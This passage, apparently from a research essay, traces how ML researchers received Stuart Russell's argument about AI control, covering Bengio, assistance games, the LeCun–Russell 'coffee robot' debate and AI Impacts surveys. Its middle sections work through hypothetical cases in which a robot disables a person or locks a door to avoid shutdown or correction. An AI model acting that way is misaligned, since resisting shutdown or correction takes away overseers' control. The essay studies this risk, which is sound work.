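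In January 2026, six years after calling himself a convert, Pearl discussed Russell's remedy in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Making Sense. He agreed with Russell about the danger but doubted his solution. The host, Sam Harris, who had also endorsed *Human Compatible*, described a machine that stays uncertain about whether it has achieved what people want. Pearl called this "a nice frame" but saw nothing to stop a new species from getting round it. He argued that an intelligent system has to explore its environment, as a baby plays with toys in a crib, and that people are part of that environment. Although the work worried him, he said he would continue his own research on AI because he wanted to understand human intelligence.

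### What the book changed for Bengio

Bengio's endorsement said that the book addressed "a fundamental challenge for humanity" and called it "Essential reading if you care about our future". He thought the danger deserved attention but would matter only in the distant future, though a reader could easily take the endorsement to mean that he thought it was urgent. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay he posted in August 2023, Bengio writes that he had read and evaluated a preprint of the book. It made him more aware of existential risk, and he understood the argument intellectually, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course.

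At the time, Bengio believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would bring large benefits well before it became dangerous. He also thought such a system would probably look quite different from existing ones, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance. Ng had similarly said he didn't know how to work productively on such a distant problem. Russell had offered assistance games as something researchers could work on now, but Bengio kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

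ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, changed his mind. He first looked for its failures, then grew increasingly impressed within a month or two. He told TIME that his reaction had been "visceral". By August 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4 and began to read more about AI safety.

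Bengio gave the book more credit that autumn in an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, published in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. He said that five or ten years earlier he might have answered that people would simply build machines to do what they wanted. Reading Russell, he had begun to see that "the problem is not so easy". When he later concluded that human-level AI might arrive soon, he put that together with the difficulty of the problem, "like, one plus one equals two".

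The two accounts are compatible. A reader might estimate the danger by multiplying the chance that human-level AI arrives within twenty years by the chance that nobody will know how to control it. The figures below are invented.

| | Arrival unlikely (10%) | Arrival likely (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks control is fairly easy (20% chance of failure) | 2% | 18% |
| Thinks control is hard (60% chance of failure) | 6% | 54% |

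A book that moves the reader from the first row to the second adds only 4 percentage points when arrival seems unlikely, but 36 when it seems likely. So *Human Compatible* could have had little visible effect on Bengio in 2019 and a large one in 2023. But he read much more about AI safety in 2023, and even without Russell's book he might have learned then that control was hard.

Bengio doesn't give Russell's standing as a reason for taking the argument seriously. He had also been warned by a student in his own laboratory. David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised, had worried about existential risk for about a decade, and Bengio told Obsolete that he "didn't really pay too much attention". Krueger's case doesn't show how Bengio would have treated an equally early warning from a senior colleague, but it does show that being in the field, and even in the same laboratory, was not enough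 to get his attention.

In his essay, Bengio says he was slow to accept the argument because it meant questioning the value of his life's work. That was painful, so he was tempted to look for reassurance. If he is right, researchers' stake in the field makes their warnings credible but also makes their colleagues reluctant to accept them. Bengio ends by urging the field to discuss the question "what if we succeed?", which Russell had been asking since the first edition of the textbook.

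Bengio has changed his own research far more than Pearl has. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI, and is its scientific director. But when he first came to see the danger as real, he recalled in Fortune (2026), "I had no notion of how we could fix the problem." More than three years earlier, he had read a book that proposed a fix, so he apparently hadn't found the proposal convincing or hadn't thought of it as something he could use.

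LawZero's "Scientist AI" is meant to understand the world rather than act in it, whereas Russell's machine acts on a person's behalf while learning what she wants. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that his approach depends on making AI honest, which he thinks developers can do by changing the training objective. Russell had hoped specialists would do this kind of rethinking, although Bengio did it after ChatGPT came out and arrived at a different design.

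Bengio also guessed that the share of ML researchers paying attention to existential risk had risen from about 0.1% to perhaps 5% by late 2023. He laughed as he gave the second figure, and he did not attribute the rise to any book.

### Assistance games and language models

Assistance games, in which a machine serves a person whose preferences it has to learn, gave researchers a way to act on Russell's argument. *Human Compatible* can't have prompted the first papers on them, because Russell and his colleagues wrote those in 2016, three years before the book came out. The Berkeley centre was founded the same year. The Open Philanthropy Project recommended a grant to it of $5,555,550 over five years, and later provided more than $12 million in further grants. The centre's growth therefore partly reflects the priorities of a funder that was already concerned about AI risk.

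The centre did attract established researchers from other universities, including the reinforcement learning researcher Satinder Singh at Michigan, the AI researcher Bart Selman at Cornell and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths at Princeton. Some members have since taken safety work elsewhere. Anca Dragan went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of both 2016 papers, became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The centre could influence the field through such people even if no company ever used an assistance game.

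Russell's approach may not have been central for everyone at Berkeley. A commenter on *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* wrote, based on hearsay, that even graduate students at the centre apparently knew little about it. Another commenter replied that Russell had been busy writing his book and talking to academics and policymakers.

The main method for turning language models into assistants came from a different group. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, people compare pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which clip they will prefer. If the reward model gives options A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

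1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of about 73%. The machine then learns whatever behaviour earns the highest predicted score. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, with people comparing written answers.

Christiano and his coauthors cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell when they explained why misaligned objectives were a concern. They evidently took both men seriously. Their method also shares Russell's idea that machines should learn objectives from people instead of taking them from a formula that an engineer writes down. Russell had worked on this since at least 2000, when he and Andrew Ng published an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning. (Ng's later remark about overpopulation on Mars did not come from ignorance of Russell's technical work.)

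But the usual version of the method departs from Russell's proposal in an important way, because the machine optimises the finished reward model's scores as if they were the true objective. Engineers may update the reward model later, but the machine has no reason to treat the scores as uncertain. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah, Russell and colleagues argued that a machine does better when learning and acting are parts of the same problem, because it can then ask about preferences when they matter.

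For example, suppose a user tells an assistant to tidy a folder. Deleting the old drafts would be worth +3 to 70% of users and −5 to the other 30%. An assistant that considers only the average gets

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6,

which is better than leaving the drafts alone, so it deletes them. Asking first, if the interruption costs 0.2, is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.2 = 1.9. In an assistance game the machine would ask, because it knows that it is uncertain about this user. A chatbot might ask too, but that depends on whether its training rewarded such questions, and people who compare single answers may prefer one that gets on with the job.

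In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. In a realistic game, a machine has to plan while uncertain about a vast range of possible goals, and it needs an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build in the video game *Minecraft*, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant reduced the number of actions that people needed. This was an advance on games about making paperclips and staples, but still far from training a general-purpose chatbot.

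Assistance games therefore seem to have had little effect on practice so far. Developers do now train assistants to infer what users want, which is closer to Russell's proposal than to the hand-written objectives he criticised, but they do this mostly through human ratings and imitation, without adopting his model. Hundreds of papers cite the original work on assistance games, which shows that ML researchers know about it, but not how many of them use it.

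### The textbook before and after

Russell could also reach researchers while they were still students. The 2009 third edition of his textbook with Norvig already warned about badly chosen objectives, and the 2020 fourth edition moved the warning from the back of the book to the front.

| | Third edition (2009) | Fourth edition (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | The designer supplies it | The machine may be uncertain about it |
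| Where readers first meet the danger of superhuman AI | Near the end, in a chapter on philosophy | In the first chapter |
| How the authors treat the problem | A discussion of ethics and risks | The same, plus sections on unknown preferences, deference to people and assistance games |

In 2009 Russell and Norvig listed six risks of developing AI. The first was that people might lose their jobs, and the last was that success might mean the end of the human race. They gave the example of a machine told to minimise human suffering. Since people will always find some way to suffer, its best plan would be to kill everyone. They also discussed Yudkowsky's ideas about designing a friendly machine. So two insiders had introduced computer science students to one of the main arguments of *Human Compatible*, and to the work of a well-known outsider, five years before *Superintelligence*.

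The warning seems to have had little effect. In the London talk of 2013, Russell described humanity's response to the prospect of superintelligent AI as "underwhelming". A respected name on the textbook was apparently not enough to make researchers worry. The passage's placement may explain this, since it came after some thousand pages on how to build the systems in question, and instructors who ran out of time would have dropped it first.

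The fourth edition of their textbook makes the argument more prominent. Russell and Norvig explain in the preface that they no longer assume the machine knows a fixed objective. The first chapter introduces the standard model and its dangers, and a later one works through the off-switch problem alongside ordinary decision theory, so a lecturer can now set alignment as a homework problem. But most chapters still teach methods that assume a known objective, because researchers have not yet developed the replacements Russell wants.

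The textbook's adoption figures don't show how many universities teach these sections. Lecturers choose their own chapters, and few could cover all 28 in one term. Russell and Andrew Critch taught a graduate course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence at Berkeley in 2018, but that was before the new edition and in the department where Russell's influence is greatest. Berkeley's introductory AI course is better known for its *Pac-Man* projects, in which students write programs that try to maximise a fixed score. Many ML researchers learn the field from other books. *Deep Learning* (2016), which Bengio wrote with Ian Goodfellow and Aaron Courville, has no chapter on controlling advanced AI.

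The textbook gave Russell a route into computer science courses, and Bostrom had nothing comparable. But a student can correctly answer an exam question on deference and still think the danger is far-fetched. A study could test whether the textbook changes what future researchers believe by comparing students whose lecturers adopted the fourth edition in 2020 with students whose lecturers kept the third. The comparison would be cleanest among students who finished their courses before ChatGPT came out.

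## Russell's critics and whether they had answered Bostrom differently

Different people reviewed the two books, so the reviews may differ only because the reviewers did. A better comparison uses researchers who responded to both Bostrom and Russell, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell come closest to having done so. Mitchell answered the two together and raised the same objection to both. LeCun mostly repeated to Russell what he had said three years earlier about fears of an AI takeover, but he argued with Russell at much greater length and conceded a little more.

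LeCun is clearly an ML researcher. He pioneered the type of neural network behind modern image recognition, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and was a leading AI scientist at Facebook throughout this period. Mitchell is a less clear case. She is a computer scientist, then at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, best known for work on how people and machines form concepts and analogies.

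### LeCun's remarks of 2016

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post from early 2016 in which LeCun discussed the "AI Apocalypse". LeCun thought it extremely unlikely and at least a few decades away. He wrote that it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn the engine off. If someone did build a malevolent general AI, he argued, other people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. The narrow one would win because it could devote all its computing power to the fight. LeCun marked the whole post as not really serious, but Muehlhauser took only the part about the fight between machines as a joke.

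City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat* reports that he made similar points in answers to questions on Quora. He said people "would have to be very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat. He also said that the will to dominate is human, and that a machine would have it only if someone built it in.

LeCun's post doesn't mention Bostrom. Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, replied on Bostrom's behalf that he knew of nobody who feared malevolent AI, and that Bostrom too thought the danger was probably decades away. LeCun presumably had some idea of Bostrom's real position by the time he debated Russell, because The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reports that he and Bostrom attended a private meeting on AI risk at the Asilomar Hotel in California. The post therefore shows what LeCun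 thought of the popular version of Bostrom's scenario, but not necessarily what he thought of the book.

### The coffee robot

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published a short article in *Scientific American* called "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and an argument broke out in the comments. Ben Pace collected the comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The debate took place about twelve days before *Human Compatible* came out, so it is evidence of how these researchers received Russell's argument, not his book.

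The first to comment, Elliot Olds, wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist being shut down, because it can't make money once it is off. He added that he had never seen LeCun address this point. Russell then expressed the same point mathematically, using a Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that chooses actions one after another to collect reward. In his example, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Russell said the best plan must include pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

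He gave no numbers, but suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 10% chance that the person will switch the robot off.

| Robot's choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Disable the person first | 1 |

The robot disables the person because 1 is more than 0.9. It feels no hatred or fear, and nobody gave it a survival instinct.

Bengio asked LeCun for his response to Russell's point, and LeCun gave five replies. He had made some of them in 2016.

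| LeCun's reply in 2019 | Among his 2016 remarks? |
|---|---|
| Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to protect itself | No |
| Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards | Yes, as the car without brakes |
| Engineers would keep a way to add new terms to the objective | No |
| Physics limits every machine, and even a virus can kill something far more intelligent | In part |
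| A machine built only to stop a rogue machine would win | Yes |

The first reply is true, but it doesn't help the person in Russell's example, because the robot disables them on its way to the coffee. The second reply matters most. LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

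Zador attacked the claim that a robot's best plan is to disable the person. He argued that unless the robot is all-powerful, other people may retaliate or send robots whose only job is to protect humans. If it is all-powerful, it has countless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

Both objections fit into the calculation. Let q be the chance that someone retaliates and stops the robot before it gets the coffee, and let c be a penalty that engineers subtract from its reward if it disables anyone. Disabling the person is now worth

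1 − q − c,

and leaving her alone is still worth 0.9. The robot therefore leaves her alone once q + c is more than 0.1. A retaliation risk of 11% would be enough without any penalty, and a penalty of 0.11 would be enough without any risk of retaliation.

Nobody in the debate had made a mathematical error. Russell's conclusion follows from his setting q and c to zero. He sarcastically asked Zador whether 2 + 2 was no longer 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. LeCun accepted the mathematics too. In *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from the same year, he said that when the computer HAL 9000 kills astronauts to protect its mission in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, it is an example of value misalignment. He added that a machine with enough power and no constraints on its objective would do damaging things to achieve it.

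The disagreement was about whether q and c would be large enough in real machines. Zador's retaliation risk protects people least from very capable machines, which is where they need protection most. A clumsy robot might face a 30% chance of retaliation, but a very capable one might cut that to 5%. With no penalty, the capable robot would then prefer to disable the person, since 0.95 is more than 0.9.

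LeCun's penalty has to grow with the value of the task. If the task is worth 100 points instead of 1, a 10% chance of being switched off lowers the robot's expected score by 10, so a penalty of 0.11 would make no difference. The penalty must also cover every way of stopping the person from switching the robot off. A robot that loses points for disabling her might lock the kitchen door instead. If it loses 0.01 through the delay, its expected score is 0.99, which is still higher than the 0.9 it would expect if she could switch it off. Zador's force field is a solution of the same kind, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

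Zador then compared the murderous coffee robot to answering a request for two numbers that add up to 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural. This raises the question of how often the best plan for an objective that people might really write down would involve disabling someone, which is a better question than whether such solutions exist. Neither side had a way to estimate how often that would happen.

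### What people will build

The rest of the debate was mostly about engineers, companies and governments. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build a machine that could kill people without also teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. She agreed that aligning machines with human values was still a difficult research problem, but she was more optimistic than Russell and expected a combination of symbolic reasoning and machine learning to help.

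Russell replied that people build misaligned machines all the time. One of his examples was social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, the largest social media company, answered that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had connected billions of people to a system with the wrong objective and then had to replace it. LeCun found this unremarkable, because companies and governments can't foresee every effect of the incentives they set and so correct them as problems appear.

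LeCun and Russell also drew opposite lessons from corporations. LeCun saw them as superhuman entities that people have kept in line with laws, with occasional failures, and he expected machines to be easier to control because engineers can change their objectives directly. Russell pointed to fossil fuel companies, which he described as pursuing a fixed objective, profit, and outwitting everyone else for decades. Nobody had designed those companies to threaten humanity, though LeCun had just said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

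LeCun eventually said he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives and should do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine that had a bad objective and that nobody could modify.

This is a fair description of their disagreement, but it leaves out a difficulty that the coffee robot illustrates. Suppose the 10% is the chance that someone rewrites the robot's objective so that it no longer fetches coffee. Judged by its present objective, the robot loses as much as if someone had switched it off, so it has the same reason to prevent the change. The ability to correct a machine later is therefore a safeguard only if engineers have already given the machine a reason to accept correction, which Russell's assistance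 games attempt to do.

LeCun also raised an objection that was harder to answer, that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system to optimise an objective, he said, but the finished system did its task without using the objective, so it couldn't come up with a new strategy for achieving it. Russell's calculation describes a machine that follows the best possible plan, and a trained system might be nothing like that. Russell had already argued that the question was what would happen if researchers kept the standard model and made machines better at achieving objectives, and that nobody needed to know yet how they would do it. LeCun's description was reasonable in 2019, but it is much less accurate for the AI agents that companies now sell.

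Bengio did the most to keep the discussion going. He summarised each side's position and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was not. Bengio's figure shows how two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive in 2019 is more than 7 million expected deaths.

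When LeCun proposed building AI systems to set the objectives of other, equally powerful ones, Bengio objected on technical grounds. LeCun had compared the idea to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio pointed out that if the discriminator stops learning, the first network settles on a single output that fools it. A machine optimising against a fixed judge of good behaviour might do the same. He also said he liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about their objectives.

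None of Russell's critics announced a change of mind. Zador agreed that alignment was important and unsolved, but he thought talk of killer robots distracted from more serious problems. LeCun said, "We certainly agree that designing good objectives is hard", which went further than his remarks in 2016, when he had treated bad objectives as a matter of stupidity. He still ended one comment by saying that they were all "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine.

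### Mitchell's common-sense objection

Mitchell published her reply, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, in the *New York Times* at the end of October 2019, three weeks after Russell's book came out. She starts with Russell's example of a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to bring carbon dioxide back to pre-industrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. She says that Russell's view expands on Bostrom's arguments, and calls the two men and those who agree with them the "superintelligentsia".

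She objects that such a machine would lack common sense and so would not be generally intelligent. She argues that human intelligence can't easily be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. An intelligent machine's objectives would therefore develop along with the rest of its intelligence as it lived in human society, rather than being "inserted" by engineers, and its common sense and social judgment would restrain it. She admits that she can't prove this.

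In the coffee robot example, LeCun expected engineers to supply the penalty c, while Mitchell expects any truly intelligent machine to acquire it without being told. Russell replies to both that a machine's objective may omit the penalty, however well the machine understands what people want.

Mitchell's argument is stronger when she doubts that engineers can insert objectives. Machines that learn from data acquire much of their behaviour in training, in ways their designers don't fully control. But if engineers can't simply insert an objective, they can't be sure of inserting a good one either, so her doubt is as much a reason for worry as for calm.

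She also doubts that a machine could combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. She borrows a question from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons carry out complex calculations, but nobody can use those calculations directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise have no access to its own circuits. It could still use a calculator, as people do, and might do so thousands of times a second.

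Some of Mitchell's essay applies better to Bostrom than to Russell. She attributes to both men the view that a machine with general human intelligence would quickly become superintelligent, which Russell treats only as a possible worst case. She thinks generally intelligent AI will take many decades, if not centuries, which is compatible with Russell's own guess of about eighty years. So the changes Russell made to Bostrom's argument hardly affected her reply, and she was as brisk with him as with Bostrom, despite his standing in the field.

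The ethicist David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, had made much the same objection in *Nature* at the start of the month. He wrote that he struggled to identify any intelligence in a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. His review shows that the objection didn't depend on expertise in machine learning, though it isn't evidence about ML researchers.

AI researchers had already used this objection against Bostrom. Davis made a version of it in his 2014 review, and Brooks said that a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. Russell quotes Brooks and defends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis against him in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article based on Russell's chapter about sceptics. He writes that the machine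 may be well aware of the problems, but they are "none of its concern". He adds that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Mitchell discussed both authors again in her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. In February of that year, she debated Russell on a podcast from the Munk Debates, a Canadian series on public questions. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack something ordinary people have, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake. Russell replied that a powerful system could have good or bad goals, and that nobody knows how to write down what "good" means in a single objective.

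The listener who wrote this account thought the two meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to steer the future toward a wide variety of goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful. If so, Mitchell could keep her definition but would still have to answer Russell's question of whether people might build a machine with the first quality and not the second. One reader compared such a machine to a person who learns that her parents hoped she would want something else, understands them completely, and still wants the same things.

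By December 2022 Mitchell had more to say about Russell's remedy, in a *Quanta* essay quoted in Mind Matters' *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims*. She discussed Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources making paper clips, and wrote that to many outsiders the alignment field looks like a religion, with "revered leaders, unquestioned doctrine and devoted disciples". Russell's technical work gave her something specific to criticise, inverse reinforcement learning, which is a technique he helped to develop for inferring goals from behaviour. She argued that people often act against their own values, that their values change, and that kindness or truthfulness depends on context in ways the technique had not come close to handling.

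She also asked whose values machines should learn. Russell had answered that question for someone else in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, where he says that nobody he knows in alignment research wants to put a single universal set of values into machines. His book calls the idea that he wants to do so the "first and most common misunderstanding" of his proposal. At the end of 2022, Mitchell thought that without a better understanding of intelligence, researchers "cannot even define the problem".

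### Russell on the sceptics

Russell is surprisingly blunt in his chapter on the sceptics, given that he hoped to win specialists over. He writes that people have put great effort into "various forms of denial" instead of thinking hard about the risk, and that some well-known AI researchers have used arguments that "hardly merit refutation". One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will.

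Russell takes other arguments more seriously. The reply he hears most often from AI researchers is that people can always switch a machine off. He answers that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that, and compares the plan to beating AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. To Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, he responds that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this does not help them against humans.

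*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report by a panel of AI experts, stated that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Russell was astonished that AI researchers would deny that their own field could succeed. He compares them to cancer biologists who announce that they have always known there would never be a cure. Since the report gave no arguments, he suspects they were motivated mainly by tribalism, an instinct to close ranks against what they saw as attacks on AI.

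Tribalism may well explain some of the hostility, but Russell's evidence for it is weak. The report was about the next fourteen years, so its dismissal of a distant possibility may just have been a careless sentence. Russell also calls members of the AI community tribal shortly before he ends by asking them to stop their "tribal name-calling". The charge is hard for them to answer, because any defence of the field can look like more tribalism.

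If Russell is right about tribalism, researchers should have treated him better than Bostrom, since he belonged to their tribe. LeCun's case supports this idea only weakly. In 2017 Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false", and added, "People have explained this to LeCun in very simple terms." In his first reply in the 2019 debate, LeCun quoted the passage in full and said Russell had called him stupid, though Russell hadn't said so explicitly.

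The remark clearly still annoyed LeCun more than two years later, and it may have made him less willing to concede anything. But it doesn't seem to have stopped him from listening, since he went on to write eight more comments and proposed the list of points on which he and Russell agreed. LeCun was no gentler. He said that anyone who built a superintelligent machine without safeguards would have to be "unbelievably stupid". Both men were probably performing for an audience as well as talking to each other.

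### Why Russell got a longer answer

LeCun's 2016 post was a few paragraphs long and partly a joke. In 2019 he answered Russell's argument point by point. Russell's standing might explain the difference. So might his coffee robot example, which gave LeCun a precise claim to attack.

The opening of the debate is slight evidence that Russell's standing mattered. Olds had made the same argument in plain words, and LeCun doesn't reply to him in Pace's transcript. Bengio then asked LeCun about "Stuart Russell's point". But Russell's version was also the mathematical one, and Bengio was a friend who had shared a Turing Award with LeCun. The messenger and the framing therefore changed together, much as they do between the two books.

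The critics' responses suggest that Russell's coffee robot is a better example than Bostrom's paper-clip machine. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) treats the two as essentially the same, and they do illustrate the same premise. But the paper-clip machine has to be powerful enough to consume the world, so a sceptic can dismiss it as science fiction. The coffee robot example needs only a person and an off button, so a sceptic has to say which assumption is wrong, as Zador and LeCun both did.

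Neither Russell's name nor his mathematics was enough on its own to get an answer from LeCun. Muehlhauser's 2016 reply quoted a technical statement of the problem by Russell, whom he described as an AI scientist. Russell wrote that if a machine optimises a function of many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a delivery company's software, scored only on speed and fuel, would have no reason to keep lorries away from a school. Muehlhauser's post drew two comments, neither from LeCun, who may never have seen it. In 2019 Russell took part in the conversation himself, under LeCun's own post, and Bengio asked for an answer. Bostrom might have got a long answer too if he had been there.

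Two other critics provide a little more evidence. Etzioni quoted an insult to Bostrom in 2016. About two months later, he began his response to Dafoe and Russell by saying he was "delighted" that they seemed to agree on three critical matters. The gap is too short for timing to explain much of that change, but Dafoe and Russell's public rebuke would have made most people more polite. Davis returned to the subject in *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with the psychologist Gary Marcus. In a passage that The Next Web quotes, they compare worrying about robot takeovers to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have done more good. Most of Davis's 2014 review was about Bostrom's premises, but this later passage is about priorities and isn't aimed at Russell in particular.

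Russell got a hearing, but he did not persuade LeCun, who called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). LeCun, who now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, says that machines will one day match people in every domain, though not through language models alone, and that "we will still be their boss" (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

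## What surveys and reader tests show

Most ML researchers have never published anything about AI risk, so LeCun, Mitchell and the other well-known critics may not be typical, and surveys cover more of the field. In the main survey series, the share of respondents who called Russell's argument a very important problem, or one of the most important, rose from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022. Both surveys presented the argument under his name, so the results don't separate the effect of his name from the effect of the argument. In a much smaller study, 28 ML researchers rated eight texts on AI safety and ranked Russell's fifth and a philosopher's last.

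Both studies took their text from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a short essay Russell published on the website Edge in 2014, five years before *Human Compatible*. Neither study tested the book or included an argument under Bostrom's name.

### Russell's argument in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first three surveys, it asked about Russell's argument using the same wording, published in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents read that Stuart Russell "summarizes an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk", and then read an excerpt from the essay.

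In the excerpt, Russell writes that the main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". His two premises are that a machine's objective may not match human values and that a capable machine will protect itself and gather resources. Both also appear in *Human Compatible*. He then makes the point about extreme values that Muehlhauser had quoted in his reply to LeCun, and ends with the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

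The excerpt is a technical argument from an insider, so it covers only one of the four combinations of author and style. It also claims much less than either book. Russell calls the likely result "highly undesirable", and the excerpt doesn't mention extinction, a fast takeoff or dates. A researcher could agree with all of it while thinking mainly of social media algorithms.

AI Impacts named Russell without saying who he was, so his name could influence only respondents who recognised it. Many probably did, because his textbook is widely used.

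*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 answers. Three of the five researchers worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and they thanked him for inspiring the study, but they chose Russell's argument to show to ML researchers. They may have expected ML researchers to take Russell more seriously, or they may have wanted a version short enough for a questionnaire.

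The later answers come from the 2022 and 2023 editions of AI Impacts' *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Does this argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
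| *Very important or higher* | *39%* | *58%* | *54%* |
| *Replies to the whole survey* | *352* | *738* | *2,778* |

The first two surveys went to authors from two leading ML conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML, and the third to authors from six conferences and journals. Response rates were 21%, 17% and 15%.

Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 1,322 people answered this one in 2023. Even if only 100 had answered it in each of the earlier years, chance would be unlikely to explain a rise of 19 percentage points. But the fall from 58% to 54% wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level even if all 738 respondents in 2022 had answered the question.

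The 2022 survey closed at the start of August, almost four months before the release of ChatGPT, which changed Bengio's mind. So the importance ML researchers gave to Russell's argument had already risen before ChatGPT came out, and it was no higher in the 2023 survey. The wider sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain the lack of a further rise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample on the questions it checked.

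AI Impacts also asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem was, compared with other problems in AI.

| Share of respondents | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as valuable to work on today | 36% | 60% | 70% |
| More valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

In 2016, 39% thought the problem very important, but only 8% thought it more valuable to work on than other problems. Many researchers seem to have agreed with Ng that there was little point in working on it yet. After ChatGPT, the share who thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems kept rising, but the shares who thought it very important or hard did not. Over the same period, the survey's forecast for when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved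 from 2060 to 2047. A researcher who had long thought the problem serious might well decide to start working on it once the forecast date moved 13 years closer. Bengio described a similar change in his own thinking.

### Why the rise doesn't measure Russell's influence

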